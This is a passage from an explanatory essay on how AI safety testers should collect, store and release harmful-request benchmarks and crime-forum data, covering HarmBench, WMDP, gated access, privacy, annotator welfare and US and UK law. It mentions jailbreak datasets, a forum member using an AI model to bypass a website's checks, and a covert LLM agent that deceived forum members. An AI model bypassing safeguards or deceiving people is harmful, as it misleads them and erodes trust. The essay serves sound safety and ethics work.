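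The researchers say they reviewed the requests and passages and trimmed anything that could give a criminal an advantage, "rendering it useless to malicious actors". In making this strong claim, they don't say how many passages they changed or whether specialists in each subject did the reviewing. They also wanted the background text to make the requests realistic and hard to satisfy with a search engine. That goal works against the trimming, because it requires passages to contain some real detail. An independent review by specialists could establish whether the trimming was enough, without reprinting any of the text.

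The requests carry an MIT licence, which lets people copy and republish them without telling anyone. There is no reliable way to count the copies or recall a passage, so Mazeika and colleagues would have had to get the trimming right before release.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, built HarmURLBench on top of HarmBench to study how reading web pages affects a model's safety. It pairs 320 of HarmBench's requests with 1,405 pages from the open web. (The study of jailbreak prompts by Shen and colleagues also found 1,405 of them, but this is a coincidence.)

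The researchers automated most of the construction. One AI model wrote search queries, and a search tool combined results from Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. GPT-4 then gave each page two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the request and one for helpfulness, meaning how far the page provided what the request asked for. The researchers kept only pages with a relevance of at least 3, and aimed for one page at each helpfulness level for each request. They found about 88% of the 1,600 pages they needed for this. Two graduate students independently re-rated 300 of the pages as a check.

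Not all of the 296 pages with the top rating are dangerous, since a quarter of the requests are for copyrighted text and a page that matches one might contain only song lyrics. The ratings could still save a criminal time, because they separate pages that provide what he wants from pages that only discuss it. A page's tone isn't a reliable guide to which kind it is, because most of the students' disagreements with the automatic ratings involved pages that were framed as warnings but still contained operational detail.

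Nawal and colleagues worried that publishing the links, stored pages or search queries would let people gather the material again, which they call "reharvesting". They made the documentation public but restricted access to the links, ratings and stored text. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *HarmURLBench*, applicants must identify themselves, and someone reviews each request by hand. Applicants must agree to use the data only for research on safety, evaluation and defences, and not to share the links or pages or build systems meant to produce harmful content. They must also cite the dataset and delete their copy of a page if its owner asks for it to be removed.

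These conditions depend on trust, because a dishonest researcher could share the files after downloading them. But the gate does keep out automatic web crawlers, which makes the collection less likely to end up in a model's training data. The dataset's page showed 16 downloads in the previous month, so few people had recent copies to share, but also few could check the data for mistakes.

HarmURLBench also avoids making more copies of the HarmBench requests it uses. Its list of links identifies each request by a code instead of repeating the text. A researcher who needs the text can look it up in HarmBench.

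HarmProfile poses a different problem because its dangerous text comes from models. Ma and colleagues collected over 80,000 harmful outputs. They say they release the categories, scoring rubrics, overall results, code and sanitised examples. They withhold raw outputs that contain working instructions, malicious code or personal information, or give them only to verified researchers. One example in their paper shows the start of a response and replaces most of the rest with a count of the missing characters, so readers can see what kind of response it was without getting all of it.

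Their ethics statement is somewhat unclear. They write that the project doesn't "produce actionable harmful content", but also that they withhold outputs containing "actionable instructions". Perhaps they mean that the paper itself contains no such content. They also publish the code, and if other people can use it to produce similar outputs, withholding the originals gives less protection than it appears to.

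### What each remedy costs

The safest way to keep a dangerous passage out of a dataset is never to write it down, so testers can use proxy questions instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for *The WMDP Benchmark* and filtered out sensitive information before release, according to Scale Labs, the research arm of a company involved in the project. The Center for AI Safety explains in its post on the benchmark that the questions cover information that is close to hazardous knowledge, correlated with it or a component of it. Experts reviewed the questions, and the team left the especially hazardous ones out of the public set. The team also took legal advice on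 US export controls.

For trams, a proxy question might cover how a ticket machine reads a date, but not how to fool it. The drawback is that the score doesn't directly measure whether someone can travel free. A tram enthusiast could answer every question without knowing how to do it, and a fare-dodger with one good trick might fail. Questions about components need particular care because several harmless-looking pieces might add up to a guide, so screeners have to consider the questions together as well as one at a time.

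WMDP can't replace a refusal test either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing publicly downloadable models, uses WMDP to measure what a model knows. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. To test whether a model would comply with dangerous requests, the toolkit needs a separate set of prompts that are actually dangerous.

A tester can also keep the structure of a crime and change the details. For example, a model might have to plan how to travel without paying in an invented city with invented ticket machines, and the plan wouldn't work in Vienna. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they gave beginners safe materials in their laboratory trial. But success on the harmless version may not predict success on the real one. If the invented trams are too simple, the test becomes a logic puzzle. Experts could check for this by running a small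 private set of real tasks and seeing whether models rank in the same order on both.

A tester who does need real answers can publish the questions and give the answer key to a trusted organisation, which marks other people's results. This keeps the corrected guides private, but it also hides any mistakes in them, which is a serious drawback for an answer key that began on a forum. Other researchers also depend on the organisation staying open and replying to them.

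For some tests, the tester can publish a hash of each answer. A hash is a code that is easy to calculate from a text but practically impossible to turn back into a long passage. Mazeika and colleagues did this for requests to reproduce copyrighted books and lyrics. Their software breaks the model's output into chunks, hashes them and looks for matches, allowing for some small differences.

Hashing works well there because the test checks whether the model reproduced a particular text. It would work poorly for grading a fare-dodging guide, because a model could describe the same five steps in other words. Hashing also doesn't protect short answers. If the secret is a four-digit code, anyone can quickly hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match.

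Marking responses on the tester's own computers keeps them away from outside companies. HarmBench has a marker that anyone can run this way, and on average it agreed with human judgements about 93% of the time, compared with about 88% for GPT-4 using instructions from an earlier study. Local marking therefore doesn't have to be less accurate, although this marker doesn't check whether what a response describes would work. Local marking also makes a test easier to replicate, because a company can change or withdraw its model at any time.

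Building the marker did involve an outside company, however. Mazeika and colleagues repeated a training process 15 times, and each time they had GPT-4 classify 10,000 to 15,000 responses. Someone with a secret answer key couldn't follow the same process without sending a lot of sensitive material to OpenAI. They might not need to, since Lin's examination study suggests that cheap models mark fairly well when the answer key is sound.

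Gated access allows replication, but reviewing applications takes time, and reviewers may favour researchers from famous universities. A tester can reduce the burden by gating only part of the dataset. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), a collection of records from AI agents repairing their work, has a smaller version that anyone can use and provides controlled access to the full records when needed. Its data aren't especially dangerous, but the same arrangement would work for a crime test.

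The checklist in *AuditRepairBench* also shows how little researchers may have to promise. It includes a question about whether authors have described safeguards for releasing risky data, and it mentions datasets scraped from the internet. But its specific advice on scraped data is about unsafe images and calls only for a good-faith effort. An author could follow that advice without considering whether a text dataset contains dangerous instructions that work.

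Stricter access controls let researchers use the material without downloading it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies sharing sensitive information with evaluators use servers that cut off access automatically after an agreed period. Someone could still take notes or photograph the screen, but copying an entire dataset would be harder. Evaluators would also be unable to repeat their work after their access ended.

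Reporting only totals is safer still, and it's often enough. A reader who wants to know whether a model refused fewer requests this year doesn't need to see the responses. But readers can't detect bad marking from totals alone. Wu and colleagues could challenge the success labels in earlier jailbreak datasets only because they had the responses. A tester who withholds all the responses should at least have an independent expert mark a random sample.

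Deleting the material prevents future leaks if the tester also deletes the copies in logs, backups and contractors' files, but then nobody can investigate a challenge to the results. A sensible compromise is to set a deletion date in advance, long enough after publication for others to raise objections. Some material is illegal even to possess, and a careful plan to release or delete it later doesn't make possessing it legal.

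### The case for open release

The argument for publishing tests anyway is strong. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that other researchers can do less to reduce misuse because governments and large AI companies keep their tests of hazardous capabilities private. Private tests also let companies assess their own models without outside checks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that disclosing internal tests and results helps outside evaluators verify companies' safety claims but also creates security risks and extra work.

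Shared tests make results comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier work had tested jailbreak methods in at least nine different ways. The length of the model's response, which researchers hadn't standardised, could change the reported success rate by up to 30%. When every group uses its own private test, a new defence may appear better than an old one only because the tests differ.

WMDP also shows that open data can support other people's research. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used it to test a new method of unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove specific knowledge. Papers and documents supplied with WMDP represented the knowledge to remove, and text from Wikipedia represented the knowledge to keep. On two small models, the new method lowered scores on biology and cybersecurity questions more than an older method did, while preserving slightly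 more general knowledge. These scores alone can't establish that the models lost the truly dangerous knowledge, but comparing the two methods would have been much harder without a shared test.

These examples support publishing questions, procedures and scores. They give much less support for publishing working guides, because WMDP removed its most hazardous questions before release and the public version was still useful. The strongest case for releasing a guide is probably that outsiders could find its mistakes, but a few independent experts with private access could find most of them.

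Withholding harmless material is also an easier mistake to correct than publishing dangerous material, which can't be taken back once published. This favours starting with a narrow release and widening it later, although testers need to set a date for reconsidering, or they may never get round to it.

### Deciding what to release

Suppose a tester has finished a test about dodging tram fares in an imaginary city. He has 100 questions, an answer key that an expert corrected, links to 60 forum threads, 6,000 responses from 20 models, the marking software and the scores. The tram company plans to replace its ticket machines in 18 months.

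He considers how much each question would help a fare-dodger who can already search the web, and what other researchers couldn't do without it. He finds that 88 of the questions are harmless to publish. The other 12 reveal faults in the machines, and rewording them to hide the faults changes what they test, so he decides to withhold them.

This affects what the test appears to show:

| Questions | Model A, correct answers | Model B, correct answers |
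|---|---|---|
| 88 public questions | 54 (61%) | 48 (55%) |
| 12 withheld questions | 6 (50%) | 10 (83%) |
| All 100 questions | 60 (60%) | 58 (58%) |

Model B did better on the questions that matter most for fare-dodging, but someone who saw only the public questions would conclude that model A was more capable. The tester therefore publishes separate scores for the withheld questions, without describing their subject, and warns that a difference of four answers out of 12 could be luck. He tells model B's developer about the results before publication, since fare-dodgers could use the scores to choose which model to try.

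The tester seals the answer key and gives it to a university laboratory that agrees to mark other researchers' results on its own computers. Because outsiders can't check the key, he asks a second expert to check 20 of the 100 answers, chosen at random. If 10 of the 100 were wrong, a sample of 20 would still miss all of them about one time in ten. The expert finds one mistake, so the tester pays for a review of the other 80.

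The researcher keeps the forum links private because the full list would help fare-dodgers find the threads. He publishes the threads' dates and languages and explains how he chose the threads, so that another researcher can build a similar collection. He also publishes the marking software, after checking that its example files don't contain the answer key.

He keeps the 6,000 responses for a year on a server where approved researchers can read them, then deletes them and the logs. The published scores remain. Six months later, the company replaces its machines, and he can publish the answer key and the 12 withheld questions, as long as no other city has bought the old machines.

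## What do researchers owe the people who write and read this material?

Forum members almost never know that a researcher has used their posts, and many would refuse if asked. Researchers can usually justify reading public posts without consent, provided they protect the writers. They have a much weaker case for using leaked private messages, or for copying a post into a test when they could have written the question themselves. They also have duties to victims named in the posts and to the people who read the posts for work.

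### What researchers tend to leave out

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) examines 28 papers that used, or considered using, data from hacks, leaks and accidental disclosures. It lists six issues for researchers to consider: whom the data could affect, whether those people can give informed consent, what harm the research might do, what safeguards would reduce it, whether the research treats any social group unfairly, and whether it serves the public interest. It checks the papers for three safeguards: secure storage, not trying to identify anyone, and controlled sharing, which means releasing only part of the data or requiring an agreement.

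Of the 28 papers, 24 didn't mention a research ethics board, the committee that reviews a university's studies for risks to people. Two had approval, but only because they also involved surveys or similar research. The other two claimed to be exempt, and Thomas and colleagues found the reasons weak, even though some of them had worked on one of those papers. Only 12 papers had an ethics section, and the proportion in the whole field was probably lower, because Thomas and colleagues had picked papers that discussed ethics. None of the forum studies described safeguards for the data, and some researchers had republished leaked databases with private information still in them.

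The papers relied on five justifications, and Thomas and colleagues answer each one:

| Justification | Reply |
|---|---|
| Other researchers have already used these data | Their work may have been unethical, and a new use needs its own justification |
| The data are public | Researchers can still harm people with public data, for example by identifying them |
| The harm has already happened | This holds only if researchers identify nobody and store the data securely. With images of child abuse, every viewing is a further harm |
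| Criminals already use the data | Using the data for defence may be ethical if it doesn't cause more harm than it prevents |
| The research is impossible without the data | This may be a good reason if the benefit is large enough and the research adds no harm |

Practice seems to have improved since 2017. The 2026 studies discussed below all address ethics, but what the researchers did doesn't always match what they wrote about it.

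### Principles for difficult choices

The main guide to these questions in computer research is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 and which has four principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and giving extra protection to those who are less able to. Beneficence means reducing possible harms and increasing possible benefits. Justice means distributing risks and benefits fairly, so a tester who took every question from Russian-language forums would place all the risk on people who write in Russian. Respect for law and public interest means following relevant laws and being open about methods.

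The principles can conflict. Openness might require a researcher to name the forum, while reducing harm might require hiding it.

DICE-E (darknet identification, collection and evaluation, with ethics), a framework that Benjamin, Valacich and Chen published in 2019, covers finding darknet sources, collecting data and judging the data's quality, along with the ethical problems of doing so. Thinking in stages is useful because each stage raises different problems. For example, a researcher has to decide whether to pay an entrance fee before seeing any posts, and can decide how to quote a post only after reading it.

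### Do public posts need consent?

Someone who posts on an open forum has chosen to show the post to strangers, and probably knows that some of them are police. Members use pseudonyms, so asking for consent would mean contacting or identifying them, which creates a risk that reading their posts doesn't. Those who agreed would also be an unrepresentative sample, and fraudsters could block research into their own fraud by refusing. If the researcher changes nothing on the forum and reports only totals, members are hardly worse off than if one more stranger had read their posts. The British Society of Criminology allows covert research in cases like this, where the ends might justify the means.

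The case against this rests on the difference between information that anyone can reach and information that its author meant for everyone. *Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues, 2025) discusses this distinction for hacked data about far-right extremists. It draws on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity", which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in the way people in that setting expect. A forum member who expects other members to read his post, reply and forget about it may not expect someone to combine it with his 400 other posts and work out where he lives.

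Waldek and colleagues also describe two Danish students who published data from the dating site OkCupid in 2016, including usernames, locations and details of sexual preferences. The students said the information was already public, but collecting it in one file made it much easier to use against people. The website hosting the file removed it after a legal claim from OkCupid.

A site's terms of service don't solve the problem. Waldek and colleagues cite a study of 543 people in which most ignored the terms when they joined a social network.

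These objections mainly concern what researchers do after reading a post. They are convincing against publishing text that can be traced to its author, but much less so against counting how many people asked about ticket inspectors. Researchers also can't dismiss the objections by saying that the writers are criminals. Nearly a third of the threads that Hoheisel and colleagues classified were harmless, and even a guilty person can suffer far more than he deserves. Thomas and colleagues give the example of the Philippines in 2016, where people suspected of using or dealing drugs were at risk of assassination, so carelessly published data from a drug market could have got someone killed.

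### Questioning members under cover

Reading a forum without consent is easier to defend than taking part in it, because reading leaves the forum as it was. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) built a system of language models that joined discussions as an ordinary member and asked questions about hacking. It took part in 104 conversations without disclosing that it was software. In a separate experiment with 20 pairs of threads on matching topics, the threads it joined gained an average of 3.85 more details useful to defenders than the threads it did not join. The 95% interval ran from 0.37 to 7.38, so the real benefit could be very small.

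The university's ethics committee approved the study after a hearing with the researchers, who also assessed the risks to personal data. The system could ask questions but not help with crimes, and it had to leave a conversation if anyone suspected it or if the subject turned to drugs, weapons or violence. The researchers watched the conversations live and reported signs of continuing harm, such as active data breaches.

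Their argument about consent is less convincing. They appeal to guidelines for observational research and say they didn't try to contact individual users, but the system asked questions and people answered. The researchers also say asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, since one aim was to see whether the system could pass for a person. That doesn't show the experiment was worth deceiving people for. They did publish a general notice on the university's website, where forum members were unlikely to see it.

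Questioning forum members can also lead them to post instructions that others can use. When researchers questioned one member, he explained in a public thread how he had used an AI model to get past a website's checks and open accounts in bulk. The researchers told the companies concerned, but other members could still read his answer. A tester who wants to know whether a method works should ask an expert in private.

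### Leaked databases

Arguments about public posts don't apply to leaked private messages. The database that Hoheisel and colleagues used contained hundreds of thousands of these messages. The researchers didn't classify the messages' content, but they used records of who wrote to whom to study how public posting relates to private contact. They couldn't have done this with public posts alone, so they could reasonably claim they needed the data. Ethics committees at two universities approved the study.

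Their ethics statement covers each of the Menlo principles, but not always convincingly. Under justice, they say they treated all threads equally to avoid selection bias. This is good sampling practice, but it doesn't address who bears the risk. They also call the risk to members minimal without discussing prosecution, although two of the six researchers work for the Dutch police and the paper recommends its approach to law enforcement. They may still be right about the risk, since the breach was about ten years old and police could have used the leaked database anyway.

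Thomas and colleagues describe how Poor and Davidson made the opposite choice. The two were studying the crowdfunding site Patreon when someone hacked it and published everything, including private messages. They decided not to use the leak, partly because they could get what they needed from the public pages. Most testers are in a similar position, since they can find plenty of realistic questions in open threads and have little reason to search private messages.

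### Paying to get in

Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, studied the trade in crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus software. They paid $200 to register on a Russian-language forum. They say the fee bought only the right to read, and that they didn't trade with members, speak to them or take part in anything illegal.

A single fee probably makes little difference to a large forum, and it can buy access to more serious criminals than open forums attract. One seller in the study charged $3,000 a month. But the money still supports the forum, and Thomas and colleagues list paying offenders among the potential harms of research. If one of 50 teams paid a $200 fee and shared its data with the rest under an agreement, all 50 could do their work and the forum would receive $200 instead of $10,000.

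Bossi and colleagues excluded forums that required payment or an invitation because they thought entering them involved more infiltration and a greater risk of harm. But their system talked to members, so they had more reason for caution than researchers who only read. Jeannot and colleagues explain the payment in their ethics section but don't mention a review board, which might have asked whether an existing archive would be enough.

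### Names and quotations

Naming a forum helps other researchers check a study and judge how far its results apply, but it also advertises the forum and makes quotations easier to trace to their authors. Hoheisel and colleagues justify their study partly by saying that they are "not referencing the original source", yet they name the forum, give the dates the leak covers and print several posts. Anyone with the leaked database could search it for those posts and find out who wrote them.

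Jeannot and colleagues replaced members' pseudonyms with neutral labels, quoted sparingly, and slightly altered some quotations so that search engines wouldn't find the originals. But the paper's full title includes the forum's web address, and the text gives the title of one seller's thread and his prices. A reader with an account could probably find him quickly.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who make fake sexual images of real women, names the two platforms, Reddit and 4chan, but replaces the names of the Reddit communities, the commercial apps and the victims with labels. It gives the size of each Reddit community only as an upper limit, so that readers can't identify the community from the exact number of posts.

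Rephrasing a post usually protects its author better than hiding the forum's name, because a search for an exact quotation can reveal both. HelpBench rewrote the Reddit questions it used, and a tester can do the same with forum posts. For example, "Do they even check tickets after midnight??" might become "is anyone checking passes on the late trams?", which is still casual and still assumes that readers know which trams the writer means. The tester should then search for the new wording, and for any unusual details left in it, to check that they don't lead to the original thread.

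### CrimeBB's agreement and commercial AI

Researchers who get their posts from CrimeBB have less freedom to decide what to publish. Hassane Amadou, Legout and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* that the data agreement prohibits redistributing "raw, deanonymized post text or user profiles", so they printed only paraphrases that kept the posts' meaning and tone. The dataset they released contains 2,438 Bitcoin addresses they judged illicit, with categories and dates, but no post text or usernames.

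Even this might identify people, because someone could search the forum for a Bitcoin address and find the member who posted it. The dataset labels that address as illicit based on a single expert's judgement. The researchers point out that the addresses were already public, but releasing the dataset also makes the accusation public.

It's less clear whether a tester could publish a whole set of questions rewritten from CrimeBB posts. Hassane Amadou and colleagues evidently thought a few paraphrases were acceptable. Bossi and colleagues decided they couldn't release a training set derived from CrimeBB, but that set paired rewritten messages with real ones, so their decision doesn't settle whether rewritten text alone could be published. A tester should ask the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre before starting.

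He should also ask whether he may send posts to a commercial AI provider. Neither paper mentions a specific rule about this, but a ban on redistribution could reasonably cover it. Hassane Amadou and colleagues ran their language model on local machines. Bossi and colleagues did too, to avoid giving personal information to AI companies. However, Bossi and colleagues also report scores for forum members' messages from an outside company's text-analysis service, so some text seems to have left their machines.

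Researchers who used other sources were less cautious. Hoheisel and colleagues sent the opening posts to OpenAI for classification, after removing web links and email addresses. Jeannot and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract details from threads. A local model could probably have done much of this work. But if a model runs only on its developer's computers, a tester has to send the developer the question, which is another reason to rewrite it first.

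### Victims and children

Posts also expose people who never joined the forum, such as someone whose bank details are for sale. Before passing posts to anyone else, the tester should remove victims' names and check that the remaining details don't identify them. An invented name can replace a real one in a prompt without changing what it tests. If he instead leaves a woman's real name in a request for a humiliating story about her, and runs it three times on each of 20 models, they could produce 60 new pieces of abuse about her, all of which he may store.

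Researchers need a plan for material about children before they start collecting, and annotators should know in advance whom to tell if they find any. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text. About 119,000 of the 4chan comments they collected had an image or video attached, and they didn't view or store any of these files. When some of the text referred to minors, they reported the thread to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives such reports. Hassane Amadou and colleagues withheld one example instead of paraphrasing it, because it advertised sexual content involving minors.

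Some forum members are probably children. The forum that Hoheisel and colleagues studied had a section for the video game League of Legends. Pseudonyms hide people's ages, so researchers can't reliably give children the extra protection that the Menlo Report calls for. The safest approach is to decide what to publish as if any writer might be 15.

### The people who read it

Annotators and red-teamers can suffer from this work even when it involves only text. In 2023, *Time* magazine interviewed four workers in Kenya who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and all four said the work had left them mentally scarred. They also said counselling was hard to get because of pressure to be productive, which their employer disputed. Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is.

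Some experiments have tested ways to make the work easier, but mostly for images. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested two changes with professional content reviewers. Showing images in black and white eased the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with. Neither method would help someone reading a description of abuse.

For text, a more useful approach is to give people less to read. Hassane Amadou and colleagues started with 23,882 Bitcoin addresses and had a language model choose 2,606 for their expert to check, a reduction of 89%, though they estimate that the model missed about a quarter of the illicit addresses. They did this to save time, but it also spared the expert a lot of unpleasant reading. They told him not to open links or attachments, but he did all the checking alone. A second reader could have shared the burden and let the researchers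 measure how often the two agreed.

Testers can reduce exposure in similar ways. Software can filter out obvious refusals so that annotators read only the remaining responses, and a tester who needs an overall error rate may need only a sample. Red-teamers also have to think up harmful requests. Working from real posts might make this easier, or might just give them more to read. They should be able to avoid particular subjects or stop without losing pay, since support may not reach the people who need it if they have to find spare time to use it.

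### When a post becomes a test question

A criminologist who studies fare-dodgers needs their actual posts, because invented ones would show nothing about them, but someone testing a model may only need a believable question. Testers can read the forum to learn what people ask and how they phrase it, then write their own questions. That makes it much harder to argue that they need to copy exact posts. The strongest case for copying is probably a test of whether models handle criminals' own wording differently, and even then testers could keep the original posts private and publish rewritten ones.

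Writers also lose more control over a post when it becomes part of a test than when a criminologist studies it. The criminologist can publish totals and delete the text, but other people can't run a test without its questions, and the tester can't recall their copies. The tester could keep a private record of which post each question came from, and remove a question from their own version if the writer asks, but that record would need careful protection.

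The benefits are also distributed differently. The AI company gets a safer product and a vendor may get paid for the test, while the forum member gets only the risk. This weakens the comparison with research that anyone can read and learn from, but it doesn't make the test unjust, since potential victims of crime also benefit.

Companies and their contractors may do this work without any equivalent of a university ethics board. They could ask an outside committee to review the test. Without revealing the test questions, they could also say whether they removed victims' names and what support they gave the people who read the answers.

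## What does the law allow researchers to collect and keep?

In the United States, a researcher who only reads and copies public posts about computer crime faces little risk of federal prosecution. The risk grows if they ask forum members for help, pay them or give them anything useful. It is a crime merely to possess some material, above all sexual images of children, and a tester could commit that crime by getting a model to produce such an image.

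### Reading, registering and asking

The most detailed official guidance is the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data* (2020), written for security firms that monitor forums where people plan hacking and sell stolen data. It has no legal force and covers only federal criminal law. It also excludes forums that trade in drugs or child abuse images, so it is little help to a tester studying what drug dealers ask chatbots. The Department doesn't appear to have updated it since version 1.0.

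According to the Department of Justice, there is "practically no risk of federal criminal liability" in reading and collecting openly posted messages without communicating with anyone. This assumes the researcher gained access to the forum legitimately. Using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in the site could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Joining under an invented name is normally lawful, but taking a real person's identity can cause legal trouble, and posing as a federal official is a crime.

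The Department is less sure about someone who ignores a forum's own rules, such as a ban on automatic copying. It cites a 2019 decision in which an appeals court sided with hiQ, a company that copied public pages from LinkedIn. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to look at information doesn't break the hacking law just by using it for a forbidden purpose, and the appeals court reaffirmed its hiQ decision in 2022. Copying an open forum therefore looks safer than it did in 2020, but a closed forum, where the researcher needs an account, is harder to judge.

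The Department says that asking general questions adds only "marginal" risk, although police watching the forum may investigate the person who asks. Encouraging someone to commit a crime, however, can itself be a crime.

Researchers face the greatest legal risk when they help forum members commit crimes. Some forums require newcomers to prove that they are criminals by handing over malware or stolen data, which may be illegal. A member who gives technical advice, knowing it will help others break into a network, could be guilty of aiding and abetting if those others go ahead. The Department therefore recommends providing no true, accurate or useful information that could advance a crime. This rules out checking an answer key by posting a model's answer on the forum and asking whether it's right, because a correct answer would give members a working method.

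Investigators may be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal, so the Department suggests writing rules for staff in advance, involving lawyers, keeping records of what staff do and why, and getting to know the local FBI office. These records don't make an illegal act legal, but they may help show what the researcher intended.

### Paying

The guidance discusses buying stolen data and software vulnerabilities. It does not discuss entrance fees, but its warnings about who receives the money apply to them too. It is a crime to pay a group that the buyer knows is a designated foreign terrorist organisation, even if the buyer does not want to support its attacks.

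Sanctions are a more likely problem. The US forbids transactions with certain people and organisations, including some in Russia, Iran and North Korea. Prosecutors must prove that a buyer broke this rule wilfully, which is difficult when the seller uses a pseudonym. But the Treasury can impose a civil penalty even on a buyer who didn't know who they were paying. A researcher can't look up a pseudonym on a sanctions list, so for an American team even a small fee, like the $200 that Jeannot and colleagues paid, would carry some risk.

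The legal risk also depends on what data the buyer receives. Prosecutors haven't usually charged companies that try to buy back their own data, and most federal laws on stolen passwords and card numbers require an intent to commit fraud or another crime. Knowingly buying other people's data is more likely to lead to an investigation, especially if it includes trade secrets.

### Downloading and keeping

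If a company buys back its stolen customer records and finds another company's records mixed in, the US Justice Department recommends that it stop reading those records, set them aside, and contact the police or the owner. Researchers do nearly the opposite with a leaked forum database, which consists entirely of other people's data. Studying a leak isn't automatically a federal crime, since most of the relevant offences require a criminal purpose, but the Department's guidance offers little support for it. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *Justice Department Issues Guidance on Online Intelligence Gathering for Cybersecurity* that state laws on receiving stolen property or holding personal information may also apply.

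US federal law forbids people to knowingly receive, possess or seek out child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and makes no exception for research. Someone who possesses fewer than three images has a narrow defence if they promptly destroy the images or report them to the police. This might protect a researcher who came across an image by accident, but not one who kept a collection.

British law is slightly more flexible about possession but stricter about how the image was obtained. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing an indecent image of a child. That defence doesn't extend to the offence of making such an image under the Protection of Children Act 1978, and courts have treated deliberate downloading as making. A researcher with a legitimate reason for possessing an image might therefore still have committed a crime by downloading it. The law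 also covers realistic images that aren't photographs, including those made with AI. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* traces this to a 1994 amendment that added "pseudo-photographs".

The safest course is to collect no images at all. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) examines a fraud in which offenders pose as someone else in sexual chats and sell customers pictures of that person, which are usually stolen. Forum members trade these pictures in packs, and some of the pictures show children. Hutchings and Pastrana collected 6,519 posts about the fraud from CrimeBB but downloaded no images or files. They also agreed in advance to report any abuse images they came across to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that gets such material taken down.

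The researchers lost surprisingly little by using only the text. They could still describe the fraud, from finding pictures to collecting the money, and suggest ways to disrupt each stage. But they couldn't tell how many of the packs contained images of children. Answering that would require a different arrangement, probably with a body that is legally allowed to handle the images.

Collecting only text still carries some risk, because some text is also illegal in Britain. The Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, again with a defence of legitimate reason. Parliament has now extended the offence to guides to making abuse images with AI. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the IWF found people sharing such guides on darknet forums in 2023. A text-only copy of a darknet forum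 could contain an illegal document, and a researcher who copies everything first and sorts it later may not notice.

### Terrorist manuals

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also been an offence to view such information online, even without saving a copy. Section 58 goes further than most laws on dangerous information because the prosecution doesn't have to show that the accused wanted to help a terrorist. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

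Read literally, this would cover a train timetable. The House of Lords narrowed it in *R v G* (2009), ruling that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, as a bomb-making manual does. A timetable is therefore not covered, even if a terrorist uses it to plan an attack.

Someone with a reasonable excuse has a defence. The Act now lists academic research and journalism as examples, along with cases where the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, what the document contained. Once the accused has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

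A university researcher who keeps a manual to check a model's answers therefore has a fairly good argument. A company's red team may have one too, because the examples aren't a complete list, but it can't be as confident that its work counts as academic. Either would have a weaker case for a copy left on a laptop two years after the project ended. A defence is raised after an accusation, so it may not prevent an arrest or the seizure of the researcher's computers.

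The law also matters to testers who never visit a forum. If a model writes a usable manual and the testing software logs it, the tester possesses a record of that information and would need the same excuse as someone who had downloaded it.

### Sharing weapons instructions

American law restricts sharing weapons instructions, and guilt depends largely on what the person sharing them intends or knows. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers explosives, destructive devices such as bombs, and weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical and biological weapons. It creates two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The first is teaching someone to make or use such a weapon, or distributing information about how to do so, intending that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving the information to a particular person, knowing that the recipient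 intends to use it for such a crime.

Neither offence covers reading or possessing instructions. A tester who publishes them in a dataset doesn't appear to commit the first offence if he doesn't want anyone to use them for violence. Suspecting that an unknown reader might do so isn't enough for the second. The second offence could apply if an applicant for a gated dataset says he wants to bomb a building and the tester sends him the file anyway.

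This law permits releases that could do a great deal of harm, so it is a poor guide to whether publishing is responsible. Other laws, including export controls on technical information, may still forbid those releases, which is why the WMDP team took legal advice before releasing even its proxy questions.

British law sets a lower threshold for criminal liability for sharing as well as for possession. Under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, distributing a terrorist publication can be a crime if the person is reckless about whether this will encourage or help terrorists. Someone who uploads a manual without meaning any harm, but knowing that it could help an attacker, would face more legal risk in the UK than in the US.

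### Personal data

Data protection law applies to ordinary posts as well as dangerous ones. In the EU and the UK, a forum post can be personal data even if its author used a pseudonym, as long as someone could reasonably work out who wrote it. Collecting, storing and sharing the post all count as processing it, and the researcher needs a legal basis for each.

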